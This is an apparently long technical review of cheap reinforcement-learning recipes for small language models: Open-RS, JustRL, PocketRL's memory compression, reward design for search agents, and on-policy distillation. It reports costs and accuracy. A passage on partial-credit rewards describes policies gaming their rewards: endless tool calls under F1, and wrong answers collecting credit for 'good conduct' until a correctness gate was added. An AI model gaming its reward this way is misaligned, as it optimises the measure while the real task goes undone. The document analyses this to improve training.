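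Qwen2.5-32B trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024 (avg@32). Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised this to 36%. The higher clipping limit brought it to 38%, the length penalty to 41%, equal token weights to 42% and dynamic sampling to 50%. *DAPO* added the changes one after another, so the gain from each depends on those already in place. The model is four times the size of the largest ones used in low-budget work, and the changes may rank differently on smaller models.

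### Open-RS and its three experiments

Dang and Ngo started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from its large reasoning model, R1. The small model could already write long solutions and scored about 63% on AMC 2023, a test of 40 competition problems. The $42 covers only the last stage of its training, not Qwen's pretraining, DeepSeek's fine-tuning, or the creation of R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

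The training problems came from two public collections, s1 and DeepScaleR. Dang and Ngo started with the 59,029 questions in s1 and kept those with an answer in the standard box notation. They then removed questions that were trivial for the starting model and used a 7-billion-parameter model to filter out unclear or multi-part ones, which left 18,615. Removing easy problems from DeepScaleR reduced it from 40,315 to 21,044.

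Training used four A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each for 24 hours. Memory limited each group to six responses. The reward combined accuracy, with a weight of 2, and format, with a weight of 1. The model earned the format reward by enclosing its reasoning in the expected tags.

In the first experiment, the model trained on the 18,615 s1 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. AMC accuracy rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps. After 200 steps it fell below 60%, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 83% to 80%. Some outputs were unreadable or no longer in English.

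For the second experiment, Dang and Ngo guessed that easier problems would stabilise training by encouraging short solutions. They used 3,000 problems from each filtered collection and 1,000 easier ones, for a total of 7,000, and lowered the limit to 3,584 tokens. AMC accuracy reached 80% within 50 to 100 steps, but it declined again after 150 to 200 steps and the mixed languages returned.

The third experiment used the same problems but replaced the accuracy reward with one that depends on length L. Such a cosine reward has the form

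r(L) = r<sub>max</sub> + ½(r<sub>0</sub> − r<sub>max</sub>)(1 + cos(πL/L<sub>max</sub>))

where r<sub>0</sub> is the reward at length zero and r<sub>max</sub> the reward at the length limit L<sub>max</sub>. For correct responses, r<sub>0</sub> is the higher of the two, so short solutions earn more. For wrong responses it is the lower, so a long failed attempt costs less than a short one. If correct responses earned 1 at length zero and 0.5 at the limit of 3,584 tokens, one with 896 tokens would earn 0.93 and one with 2,688 tokens would earn 0.57.

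Responses stayed between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,500 in the second experiment. AMC accuracy peaked lower, at 72.5%. Some responses still mixed languages after 200 steps, although the prompt now specified English only.

The lower peak may come from combining a length reward with GRPO. When all six responses to a prompt are correct, a plain accuracy reward has no effect. The cosine reward still ranks them by length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into advantages of normal size, so the model can learn only to be brief from such a group. When all six are wrong, the longest responses get the positive advantages.

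| Model | Steps | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 28.8% | 62.9% | 82.8% | 48.9% |
| Open-RS1 (first experiment) | 100 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 83.8% | 53.0% |
| Open-RS2 (second experiment) | 50 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 55.7% |
| Open-RS3 (third experiment) | 50 | 46.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 56.3% |
| DeepScaleR | 1,750 | 43.1% | 73.6% | 87.8% | 57.0% |

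DeepScaleR, an earlier project, trained the same starting model on about 40,000 problems. No single Open-RS model achieved both headline results, 80% on AMC and 46.7% on AIME. The AIME score is 14 of 30 problems, while Open-RS2 solved 9. The starting model's 62.9% on AMC is not a whole number of problems out of 40, so it must be an average over several samples, whereas the Open-RS scores are consistent with a single answer per problem.

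The price also needs adjusting. The first experiment ran 500 steps in 24 hours. At that speed, the 50-step checkpoints took about 2.4 hours, or $4, and were trained on roughly 600 problems instead of 7,000. But Dang and Ngo had to train well past step 50 to learn that it was the best place to stop. Three 24-hour runs would cost $126, which is closer to the price of the whole project.

### Whether a plain recipe is enough at 1.5 billion parameters

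Many projects have responded to such instability with extra techniques, including length penalties, several training stages with different length limits, and repeated resets of the reference model. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model of this size needs them. They started from the same distilled model as Open-RS and used GRPO with a reward based only on correctness, one training stage and fixed settings. They used no reference-model penalty, length penalty or filtering of problems by difficulty, and their only addition was DAPO's higher clipping limit.

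*JustRL* raised its first model's average accuracy on nine mathematics tests from 37.7% to 54.9%. From the same starting model, ProRL-V2 reached 53.1% using nine training stages, and DeepScaleR reached 44.9%. With the same settings, *JustRL* improved a second model, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, from 56.7% to 64.3%. QuestA, the best elaborate recipe for that model, adds partial solutions from larger models to the questions and scored 63.8%. Each *JustRL* model comes from one run, so its leads of half a point to two points over QuestA and ProRL-V2 are best treated as ties.

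He et al. estimate that they used half as much computation as ProRL-V2. They multiplied the number of responses by the maximum length, although their own responses soon averaged only 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, well below their limit of about 15,000. For recipes with dynamic sampling, they also assumed that filtering discards half of all groups. Without that assumption, the plain recipe and QuestA would need similar amounts of computation.

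The *JustRL* run, however, used 32 A800 cards for about 15 days, or 11,520 GPU-hours, which is 120 times as many as a 24-hour run of Open-RS. *JustRL* therefore supports using simple recipes, but it doesn't show that $42 buys the same result.

It also suggests a cause for the late decline of Open-RS. The distilled model at first wrote 7,000 to 8,000 tokens per response on He and colleagues' training problems. Open-RS allowed about half that, and in its first experiment the average length started near the 4,096-token limit, so many responses must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Those responses received no accuracy reward, however good their reasoning was. The *JustRL* model had room for 15,000 tokens, shortened its responses without any length penalty, and improved over more than 4,000 steps.

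The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because the two recipes also differ in batch size. Open-RS processed about 75 responses per step and *JustRL* 2,048, and small batches make each update much noisier. A useful test would change only the limit in the Open-RS recipe, raising it, although longer rollouts would leave time for fewer steps in the 24 hours.

He and colleagues also tested two additions to their recipe. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 50% instead of 55% when they added DAPO's length penalty on the last 4,000 tokens, and at 45% when they also added a more lenient checker. Both variants more than halved the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices of tokens are. They did not test the checker without the penalty, and they seem to have run each variant only once.

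The same kind of penalty raised accuracy by three points in the *DAPO* experiments, but there it was added to several other changes, and the model had 32 billion parameters and had not learned long reasoning beforehand. For a distilled model that already writes too much, a generous length limit with no length reward is the better first choice. If there is too little memory or money for a high limit, it is essential to evaluate often and stop early, because all three Open-RS experiments peaked within about 100 steps.

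### How PocketRL fits a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer card

An RTX 5090 is a graphics card for gaming PCs, with 32 GB of memory. Chung and Du calculate that standard training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps 113 GiB in memory throughout, not counting activations. PocketRL reduces this to 18 GiB.

| What stays in memory | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights for generating rollouts | 14.19 GiB | shared with training |
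| 16-bit weights for training | 14.19 GiB | 14.19 GiB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 28.37 GiB | none |
| Rounding remainders | none | 3.04 GiB |
| Adam's running averages | 56.74 GiB | 0.61 GiB |
| **Total** | **113 GiB** | **18 GiB** |

**Projected gradients.** The largest saving comes from storing Adam's averages in compressed form. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the gradient is a sum over all tokens t in the batch:

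G = Σ<sub>t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>x<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the layer's input activation for token t, a vector of k numbers, and g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each row of G is therefore a weighted sum of activations. If all activations lay in one plane, the rows of G would lie in it too, and two numbers per row would describe the gradient exactly.

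Real activations are not that simple, but they do concentrate in relatively few directions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 128 directions, about 7% of those available, captured 68% of the activations' squared length. Chung and Du's method, ActGRA, uses this in four steps:

1. Every eight updates, the software forms 128 random mixtures of activations from the current batch. Directions in which the activations are large dominate these mixtures.
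2. It converts the mixtures into 128 perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix Q.
3. At each update, it computes the projected gradient S = GQ straight from the projected activations, without ever storing G. Adam keeps its average of the gradient in these 128 coordinates, plus a single average of the squared gradient per row.
4. It multiplies the resulting step by Q<sup>T</sup>, which turns it back into a change to the full weight matrix.

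For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, standard Adam stores 33.6 million numbers, while ActGRA stores about 1.05 million, including Q. LoRA also saves this memory, but it restricts the total change in a matrix to a fixed low rank. ActGRA restricts only the individual updates, and because Q changes every eight updates, the total change can spread over many more directions.

**Rounding remainders** replace the 32-bit copy of the weights as the way to preserve small updates. In the common 16-bit format (BF16), neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000001 is much smaller than half that gap, so without the remainders, rounding restores the old value each time and the weight never changes.

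PocketRL stores only the 16-bit weight and a four-bit count of what rounding removed, measured in sixteenths of the gap. It adds this remainder to the next update before rounding again. In the example, one sixteenth of the gap is about 0.0000076, more than seven times the update, so the software rounds the count up at random about 13% of the time, which makes it correct on average. After roughly 60 updates in the same direction, the total passes half the gap and the weight moves to the next number. The 16-bit weights are always current, so the generator can use them directly and doesn't need its own copy.

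Chung and Du gave an autonomous AI research agent the goal of training a competitive 7-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090. The agent found both methods and wrote the original code. Chung and Du then repeated its experiments and extended them with more models and random seeds.

### What the compression did to accuracy

Chung and Du trained with Dr. GRPO on 8,552 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each step used 16 prompts and eight responses per prompt, each of at most 3,000 tokens. They compared ActGRA with uncompressed gradients and with LoGRA, an earlier method that projects gradients onto random directions. The scores are avg@8 over six mathematics tests, with the standard error over three seeds in brackets.

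| Training | 7B accuracy | 7B cost | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | – | 10.0% | – |
| Uncompressed | 40.1% (0.7) | $46.42 | 30.3% (0.2) | $6.53 |
| LoGRA | 41.8% (0.3) | $7.93 | 32.5% (0.2) | $5.66 |
| ActGRA | 43.0% (0.2) | $4.71 | 32.9% (0.2) | $5.31 |

Most of ActGRA's tenfold cost saving at 7 billion parameters comes from replacing two H100 data-centre cards with one RTX 5090, which rents for about a fifth as much as a single H100. Training time fell only from 7.8 hours without compression to 7.3 with ActGRA. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fits on an RTX 5090 even without compression, and ActGRA cuts its training cost by only about a fifth. Its ActGRA run cost more than the larger model's because it had 700 updates instead of 500.

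Compression improved accuracy, which is odd. Chung and Du suggest that restricting the updates keeps the model from fitting noise in the rewards. The learning rate may also explain the gain. Every method used a rate of 0.000001 in the main runs, and Chung and Du report no search over rates for uncompressed training. ActGRA scales its steps differently, so the same nominal rate may suit it better. The evidence that compression helps is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not reduce accuracy, which is good.

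In further tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Chung and Du changed one part at a time and measured accuracy on MATH-500 after 500 updates:

- Replacing the fitted directions with random ones lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 55.4%. Random directions kept 7% of the gradient's squared size and fitted ones 45%.
- Reducing the number of directions from 128 to 32 lowered it only to 67.7%.
- Removing the rounding remainder lowered it from 69.1% to 60.9%. Four-bit remainders, eight-bit remainders and a full 32-bit copy of the weights all did about equally well.
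- Raising the learning rate fourfold changed little (68.8%), but a tenfold increase lowered accuracy to 51.7%.

However, the size of the retained gradient does not alone determine the scores. LoGRA discards most of the gradient, but with its own step-size controller it scored within half a point of ActGRA on the six tests at 1.5 billion parameters.

LoRA matched ActGRA at 68.8% when each used its best learning rate. On a 7-billion-parameter model at rank 128, LoRA ran out of memory on the RTX 5090. A lower rank or 4-bit frozen weights would need less memory, but Chung and Du report neither for this model, so LoRA remains a serious alternative for someone who already has a working setup.

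Much of the rise from 13.4% to 43.0% reflects little new mathematical ability. On MATH-500, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.2% with random sampling but 50.0% with greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues, also using greedy decoding, had found that the same model scored 50.6% with the standard Qwen prompt template but 69.0% when given only the question. The trained model scored 79.9%, about 11 points above the best of these untrained results, although the scoring protocols differ.

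Liu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different templates. Accuracy differed widely at the start, but all three reached around 40% when trained on suitable problems. With the Qwen template, training on 8,000 grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Training seems to have restored an ability that the template had suppressed.

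### Comparing the prices

Costs can be compared only when the starting model and the hourly price of the hardware are known. Among the runs for which both are reported, Dang and Ngo estimated the cost of DeepScaleR, and Chung and Du estimated the cost of Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Liu and colleagues. The hourly prices for Open-RS and the two earlier projects are calculated from their total costs and running times.

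| Run | Starting model | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 96 (A40) | $0.44 | $42 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,920 (A100) | $1.89 | $3,629 |
| PocketRL, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.2 (RTX 5090) | $0.645 | $5.31 |
| PocketRL, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 (RTX 5090) | $0.645 | $4.71 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 216 (A100) | $0.52 | $112 |
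| PocketRL, 27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 36 (RTX 5090) | $0.645 | $23.53 |

The higher of the two A100 prices is more than three times the lower, which dates from November 2026 and matches a single provider's quote for the 40 GB version of the card. At DeepScaleR's hourly price, Oat-Zero would have cost about $408. Oat-Zero scored 45.0% on Chung and Du's six tests, two points more than PocketRL. Almost all of that difference comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. PocketRL's average is otherwise in line with six released models that started from the same base and cost between $54 and $1,077.

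The cost of identical work is a fairer measure of the software. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps cost $1.40 with PocketRL on one RTX 5090, and $6.42 with the cheapest of five other public code bases on two. At 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were $1.17 and $1.62, so a small project with a working setup has little reason to switch. The full 7-billion-parameter run cost less than five times $1.40 because responses shortened during training, from about 1,100 tokens to about 600 on MATH-500.

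The 27-billion-parameter model is larger than what is usually called a small model, but its run also cost less than $50. Its average score rose from 47.9% to 64.7% in 100 steps. This test also limited responses to 3,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses GRPO to train an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions with a search tool. Training on one machine with four GPUs raised exact-match accuracy from 9% to 27–31%, depending on the reward. The machine came from a compute grant, and the table leaves out this run because its cost can't be estimated without a running time or an hourly price.

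All of these prices exclude storage, evaluation and failed attempts. Three seeds of the 7-billion-parameter PocketRL run cost about $14. The prices also exclude the much larger cost of training the starting models. Open-RS started from a model that had learned from R1's solutions, and PocketRL's smaller runs started from models that Qwen had specialised in mathematics. When Liu and colleagues applied Dr. GRPO to Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such specialisation, the improvement was minimal, but it was much larger after further pretraining on mathematical text.

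## When correct answers are too rare to reward

In GRPO, when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards have no effect on the policy. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, this happens whenever a group is entirely right or entirely wrong. The models that learned mathematics for less than $50 solved enough of their training problems to produce plenty of mixed groups, but many smaller models solve too few.

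Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and the software samples G independent rollouts. The probability that they all earn the same reward is

p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>

L20-Edu-135M, the model that Li built from scratch on one GPU, solved 1.82% of the GSM8K test problems before reinforcement learning. If answers are sampled in groups of eight, the chance that all eight are correct is negligible and the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.9818<sup>8</sup> = 0.86, so about 86% of groups would have no effect on training.

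The true share of groups with equal rewards is probably higher, because problems differ in difficulty. A model could also reach 1.82% by solving one problem in twenty with a probability of 36.4% and the others never, in which case 95% of groups would have equal rewards. Any variation in difficulty raises the share, because the formula is convex in p, so its average across problems is never below its value at the average p.

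If the objective includes a KL penalty, these groups' only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference model. *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models*, a UCLA thesis, switches off the penalty for groups with equal rewards when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with LoRA to multiply multi-digit numbers. This performed substantially better than ordinary GRPO, which was unstable and stopped improving on the harder problems.

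Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends logging from the first step the share of groups in which all answers get the same reward, and counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately. A model can still learn when this share is high. In one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, about 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss, and Verma nearly stopped it, but the model was learning from the other steps, where the average reward was 0.48.

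### Reinforcement learning on L20-Edu-135M

Li rewarded only exact final answers. After GRPO with responses of up to 192 tokens, the number of correct answers fell from 24 to 21 of 1,319. In a run with up to 320 tokens, it fell to 16, or 1.21%. Li hypothesizes that the model solved too few problems for group comparisons to provide a useful signal. The training settings, answer extraction and random variation could also explain the result, and Li ran each version only once.

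The fall from 24 to 16 correct answers may be chance. Counts this small have a standard deviation of roughly their square root, so the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. Answer extraction may also have contributed, because after the 320-token run the program could extract an answer from only 75.6% of responses. If the starting model had always given an answer, losing a quarter of them would by itself reduce 24 correct answers to about 18.

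A shortage of correct answers explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a drop in accuracy. Groups whose responses all get the same reward don't change the policy, except through any KL penalty. The few groups that mix correct and incorrect answers can do harm if the correct ones are lucky guesses. In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, which also reinforces any faulty reasoning before the answer. Many GSM8K answers are small whole numbers, so guesses may account for some of the 24, but Li does not report how many.

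### Why a model scores close to zero

A model can score near zero because it lacks the ability or because something keeps the checker from detecting it. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to work in the second case.

In Verma's first serious attempt, the task was far beyond the base model, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. A later attempt used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Every response again failed the check, this time because a 256-token limit cut it off. With a 1,024-token limit, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

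The prompt can matter as much as the length limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long default prompt with a minimal message, which multiplied the untrained Qwen3.5-0.8B's exact-match score by 6.6. Choosing the best of 12 variants multiplied it by about 1.7 again, for a total of about 11 times as many correct answers.

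In *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, 2025), Qwen2.5-0.5B had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its average exact match over seven benchmarks started at 0.006, a third of L20-Edu-135M's starting rate. That score was misleading, because the model could read an answer from a text but could not manage the search procedure. When the researchers gave it the right passage and asked for a direct answer, it scored 0.386 on Natural Questions, one of the seven benchmarks. PPO with an all-or-nothing reward then raised the average to 0.238. The low starting score therefore did not prevent the model from learning, although L20-Edu-135M may have lacked the arithmetic itself.

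Before changing the algorithm, it is worth sampling a few dozen groups, counting the truncated responses and the ones the checker cannot parse, and reading some of the rest. This takes almost no compute compared with a training run.

### Three rewards for a small search agent

For their main experiment, Jayadas and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. The model writes a search query, the software adds five Wikipedia passages to the text, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a limit of ten turns or 8,192 tokens. The loss excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. Each training step used 64 questions with five rollouts per question.

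The researchers compared three rewards and changed nothing else. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer word for word, and 0 otherwise. The partial-credit reward is token F1, which measures the overlap in words:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "University of Leiden" and the model answers "Leiden University", P is 1, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, while the all-or-nothing reward is 0. The third reward adds a floor for answers with no overlap:

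r = F1 if F1 > 0; 0.1 if F1 = 0 and the format is valid; 0 otherwise

Suppose five rollouts have F1 scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. None is an exact match, so with an all-or-nothing reward the group has no effect on training. With F1 as the reward, the advantages are +1.63, +0.72, and −0.78 for each of the other three.

The nine runs used three random seeds for each reward. The scores below are exact match at the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps, averaged over the seven benchmarks that Kotoge and colleagues used. The untrained model scored 0.092. The last column gives the share of rollouts that ended without a usable answer on the four benchmarks whose questions need several facts.

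| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Aborted rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 12.7% |
| F1 with format floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 5.0% |

The best run used plain F1. It reached 0.352 after 310 steps and was still improving. A full run of about 312 steps would cost $120 to $140 at rental prices. Six of the nine runs were shorter, so the whole comparison would cost roughly $900.

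All three rewards worked, but the all-or-nothing reward was worst at every seed. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last at all three seeds with probability (1/3)<sup>3</sup> = 1/27, or 0.037. The researchers had singled out this reward before the test but had not predicted that it would lose, so they also give 0.074 for a two-sided test and 0.111 for the chance that any one of the three would come last every time. They also chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report scores. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and the all-or-nothing reward at seed 44 is clearly larger than the resulting bias.

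That gap also depends on when training stops. The all-or-nothing run at seed 44 rose from 0.249 at 180 steps to 0.318 at 310, slightly above the run with the format floor. Training with the sparse reward may only be slower, which would still matter on a small budget.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the deficit comes from groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Early in training, about 4.6% of rollouts matched exactly, so at least 79% of groups of five would have had equal rewards. When the exact-match rate peaked at 20% to 22%, about 31% of groups would have. The all-or-nothing reward produced the smallest gradients at every seed, as this explanation predicts. But they did not log the spread of rewards within groups, so the mechanism remains untested.

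Partial credit seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model to finish its rollouts. Before training, nearly three quarters of rollouts had no valid answer, mostly because they reached the token limit. Under F1, a wrong but finished answer often earns some reward, while under the all-or-nothing reward it scores the same as a rollout that never finished. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the number at which all three models did best, the all-or-nothing model was the most accurate, at 0.386 compared with 0.378 and 0.341 for the other two.

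F1 does not always beat exact match as a reward. The same paper cites a study by Xu and colleagues on models of 3 billion parameters and above, in which F1 did worse because the policy stopped giving final answers. F1 did better only after they added a penalty on the model's actions. Another study cited in the paper found F1 better at 7 billion parameters, though with a single seed. Model size therefore does not explain the disagreement, and nobody yet knows what makes the policy stop giving final answers.

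### Partial credit that rewards the wrong thing

Partial credit restores the spread of rewards within each group, but the model learns whatever earns the credit. In the bachelor's thesis *No Supervision, No Problem*, Steringa trained four Qwen models with GRPO on 240 GSM8K problems, using six rollouts per problem and five runs per model. A response earned 0.4 for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and another 0.6 if the answer was also correct.

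Accuracy on 60 test problems rose by 3 to 9 points for the three 1.5-billion-parameter models but fell from 44.7% to 11.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. That model learned the format as well as the others, but its responses shrank to about 30 tokens, a third the length of theirs, which left little room for calculation. Steringa concludes that the model was too small to learn both format and mathematics.

The experiment doesn't establish this. The learning rate was 0.00002, twenty times the rate in PocketRL and the search-agent runs. Training was unstable, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points in final accuracy between runs. The untrained model also received the question without the template, and its answer was marked correct if either of its last two numbers was right. These differences in testing may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

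The size of the format reward may matter too. In a group of six with one correct response, three wrong ones in the right format and two in the wrong format, Steringa's reward gives scores of 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.37, so the well-formatted wrong answers get a positive advantage. If format alone earned 0.1, the mean would be 0.22 and the same answers would get a negative advantage. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when no response is correct, a format reward of 0.1 produces the same advantages as one of 0.4. A small format reward can therefore help at the start and become harmless once correct answers appear, as the floor in the search-agent experiment apparently did.

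A reward that includes partial credit also no longer measures accuracy. At seed 44, the search agent trained with the floor had the highest peak training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak exact-match rate (20.5%).

Verma met a more elaborate version of the problem with a search agent of 4 billion parameters. F1 alone led to endless tool calls, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600. Another version added four terms for good conduct:

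r = F1 + w<sub>g</sub> · grounding − w<sub>c</sub> · cost − w<sub>r</sub> · redundancy − w<sub>a</sub> · malformed calls

Grounding is the overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages, cost is the number of searches, and redundancy measures repeated queries. The w's are fixed weights. At step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was 88%, but exact match on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% since step 500. The run collapsed at step 1,302, and after Verma doubled the length limit, it collapsed again at step 1,416.

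The sum pays for good conduct even when the answer is wrong. If a wrong answer collects 0.4 from the extra terms, it beats an answer with an F1 of 0.3 and nothing else. Verma's remedy, a correctness gate, multiplies the extra terms by a factor that depends on F1:

r = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (extra terms)

The factor is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. In the example, the wrong answer now earns no reward. Verma reports that this ended the exploitation and that a version without the gate did worse in a later comparison.

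The size of the benefit is unclear. Verma's best agent also used a separate technique to keep its outputs varied, and its average was 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset. The gate also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong, so failed attempts are not penalized for pointless searches. Most importantly for very small models, the gate does not help when correct answers are rare. If F1 is almost always zero, the gate stays shut and the reward is as sparse as before, so Verma recommends starting with SFT, partial credit or easier problems.

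### More successes before or during training

SFT on demonstrations can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning starts. In Kotoge and colleagues' experiments, SFT on a teacher's correct search sessions followed by PPO reached 0.289, compared with 0.238 for PPO alone. SFT alone reached 0.275, which was already most of the gain. Li found no improvement from training L20-Edu-135M on worked GSM8K solutions. The model solved 21 of the 1,319 problems after SFT, three fewer than before. A model that small may need demonstrations of simpler arithmetic.

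Steringa argues that SFT is unnecessary, but the evidence is of little use for models that rarely succeed, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B already solved 72% of the problems before GRPO. It reached 78.7% after GRPO, while the distilled model that Open-RS also started from reached only 59.1% and took almost three times as long to train. The distilled model writes long solutions, and training cut every response off at 300 tokens. It scored 67.1% before GRPO when given the same template as the trained models, so GRPO probably made it worse. The comparison shows how a short response limit can hurt a model that writes long solutions.

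**Easier problems.** The clearest evidence for starting with easier problems comes from the UCLA thesis. *An Improved Post-Training Framework for Small Language Models* adds a sampler that shifts training towards the kinds of problem at the edge of the model's current ability. The thesis reports a substantial gain from this change, and these scores for its best model:

| Digits in the two numbers | Before training | After training |
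|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 3 and 3 | 30% | 94% |
| 4 and 4 | 0% | 92% |
| 5 and 5 | 0% | 69% |
| 6 and 3 (not in the training data) | 1% | 80% |

Training only on four-digit multiplication would have given the untrained model almost no reward. With shorter problems, the model earned rewards from the start, and the procedure it learned carried over to longer ones. Multiplication suits this approach unusually well because the same steps solve problems of every size. Word problems may need several kinds of easier exercise.

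To guide the choice, Verma suggests scoring one batch before training and sorting its groups into all right, all wrong and mixed. At a success rate of 20%, only 17% of groups of eight would have equal rewards under the formula, compared with 86% at L20-Edu-135M's rate.

At a success rate of 1.82%, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 would reduce the share of groups with equal rewards from 86% to 31%, but it would require eight times as many rollouts per problem. A developer could use the same 64 rollouts to sample eight problems eight times each. Both plans yield 1.2 correct responses on average, but the smaller groups yield more mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses (1.1 compared with 0.7). Larger groups are therefore useful mainly when there are few suitable problems, because each problem is more likely to produce a mixed group. Jayadas and colleagues note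 that groups of more than five might have removed the deficit of their all-or-nothing reward, but they did not test this.

DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers all receive the same reward, requires a similar amount of computation. If 1.82% of answers were correct, the software would generate about seven groups of eight answers for each group it kept. The UCLA thesis also tested DAPO's changes together, and this was the only one of its three modifications that didn't produce a substantial gain.

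### Distillation during training

A teacher can provide a signal even when every answer is wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a stronger model computes the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token at every position. Training then reduces the divergence between the two models:

L = Σ<sub>t</sub> KL(π(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) ‖ π<sub>teacher</sub>(· | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>))

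Here y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the part of the response before token t. SFT on the teacher's text shows the student only good examples, whereas this method corrects the student's own mistakes. The student gets a signal on every token, so the signal does not depend on a correct final answer.

Kotoge and colleagues combine this idea with reinforcement learning. Their student is Qwen2.5-0.5B, and their teacher is a model with 3 billion parameters that PPO had already trained to search. The student first learns from the teacher's correct sessions, matching both the text and the teacher's probabilities. PPO then trains it with the reward

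r(x, y) = 1 if the answer is correct; −β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>teacher</sub>) otherwise

Correct responses get the full reward even if the teacher would have searched differently. Wrong responses get a lower score the further they are from the teacher's behaviour, so two wrong responses rarely get the same score.

| Training of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| PPO | 0.238 |
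| On-policy distillation only | 0.240 |
| SFT on the teacher's sessions, then PPO | 0.289 |
| Distillation on the teacher's sessions | 0.298 |
| The same, then PPO without the teacher | 0.306 |
| The same, then PPO with the teacher penalty on all responses | 0.314 |
| The same, then PPO with the penalty on wrong responses only | 0.329 |
| Teacher (3 billion parameters) | 0.353 |

Most of the improvement comes from distillation on the teacher's sessions before PPO starts. Using the teacher during PPO adds another 0.023. The scores seem to come from single runs, and in the experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B the same method's scores varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so the order of the last few methods is uncertain. The full method also beat PPO and plain distillation with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, which makes it more likely that the benefit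 is general.

On-policy distillation did poorly when it started from an untrained student. Such a student writes search sessions so bad that the teacher ends up correcting text it would almost never produce itself. Verma also advises running SFT first if the student can't yet write well-formed tool calls.

The algorithm also mattered. When Kotoge and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, training collapsed early, even with the initial distillation and the teacher's guidance. None of the nine GRPO runs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a newer and somewhat larger model, diverged. Its best run without a teacher scored 0.352, above the smaller student's 0.329, though the two projects used different training questions and numbers of passages. A better starting model may therefore remove the need for a teacher.

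Where a teacher is necessary, it adds little training time because it only computes probabilities. It lengthened Kotoge and colleagues' training by 9.5%. However, its weights take up memory, about 6 GB for 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. The teacher and the model being trained must also share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because otherwise their probabilities refer to different units. Verma adds that the software must format conversations identically for both models and exclude retrieved text from the loss.

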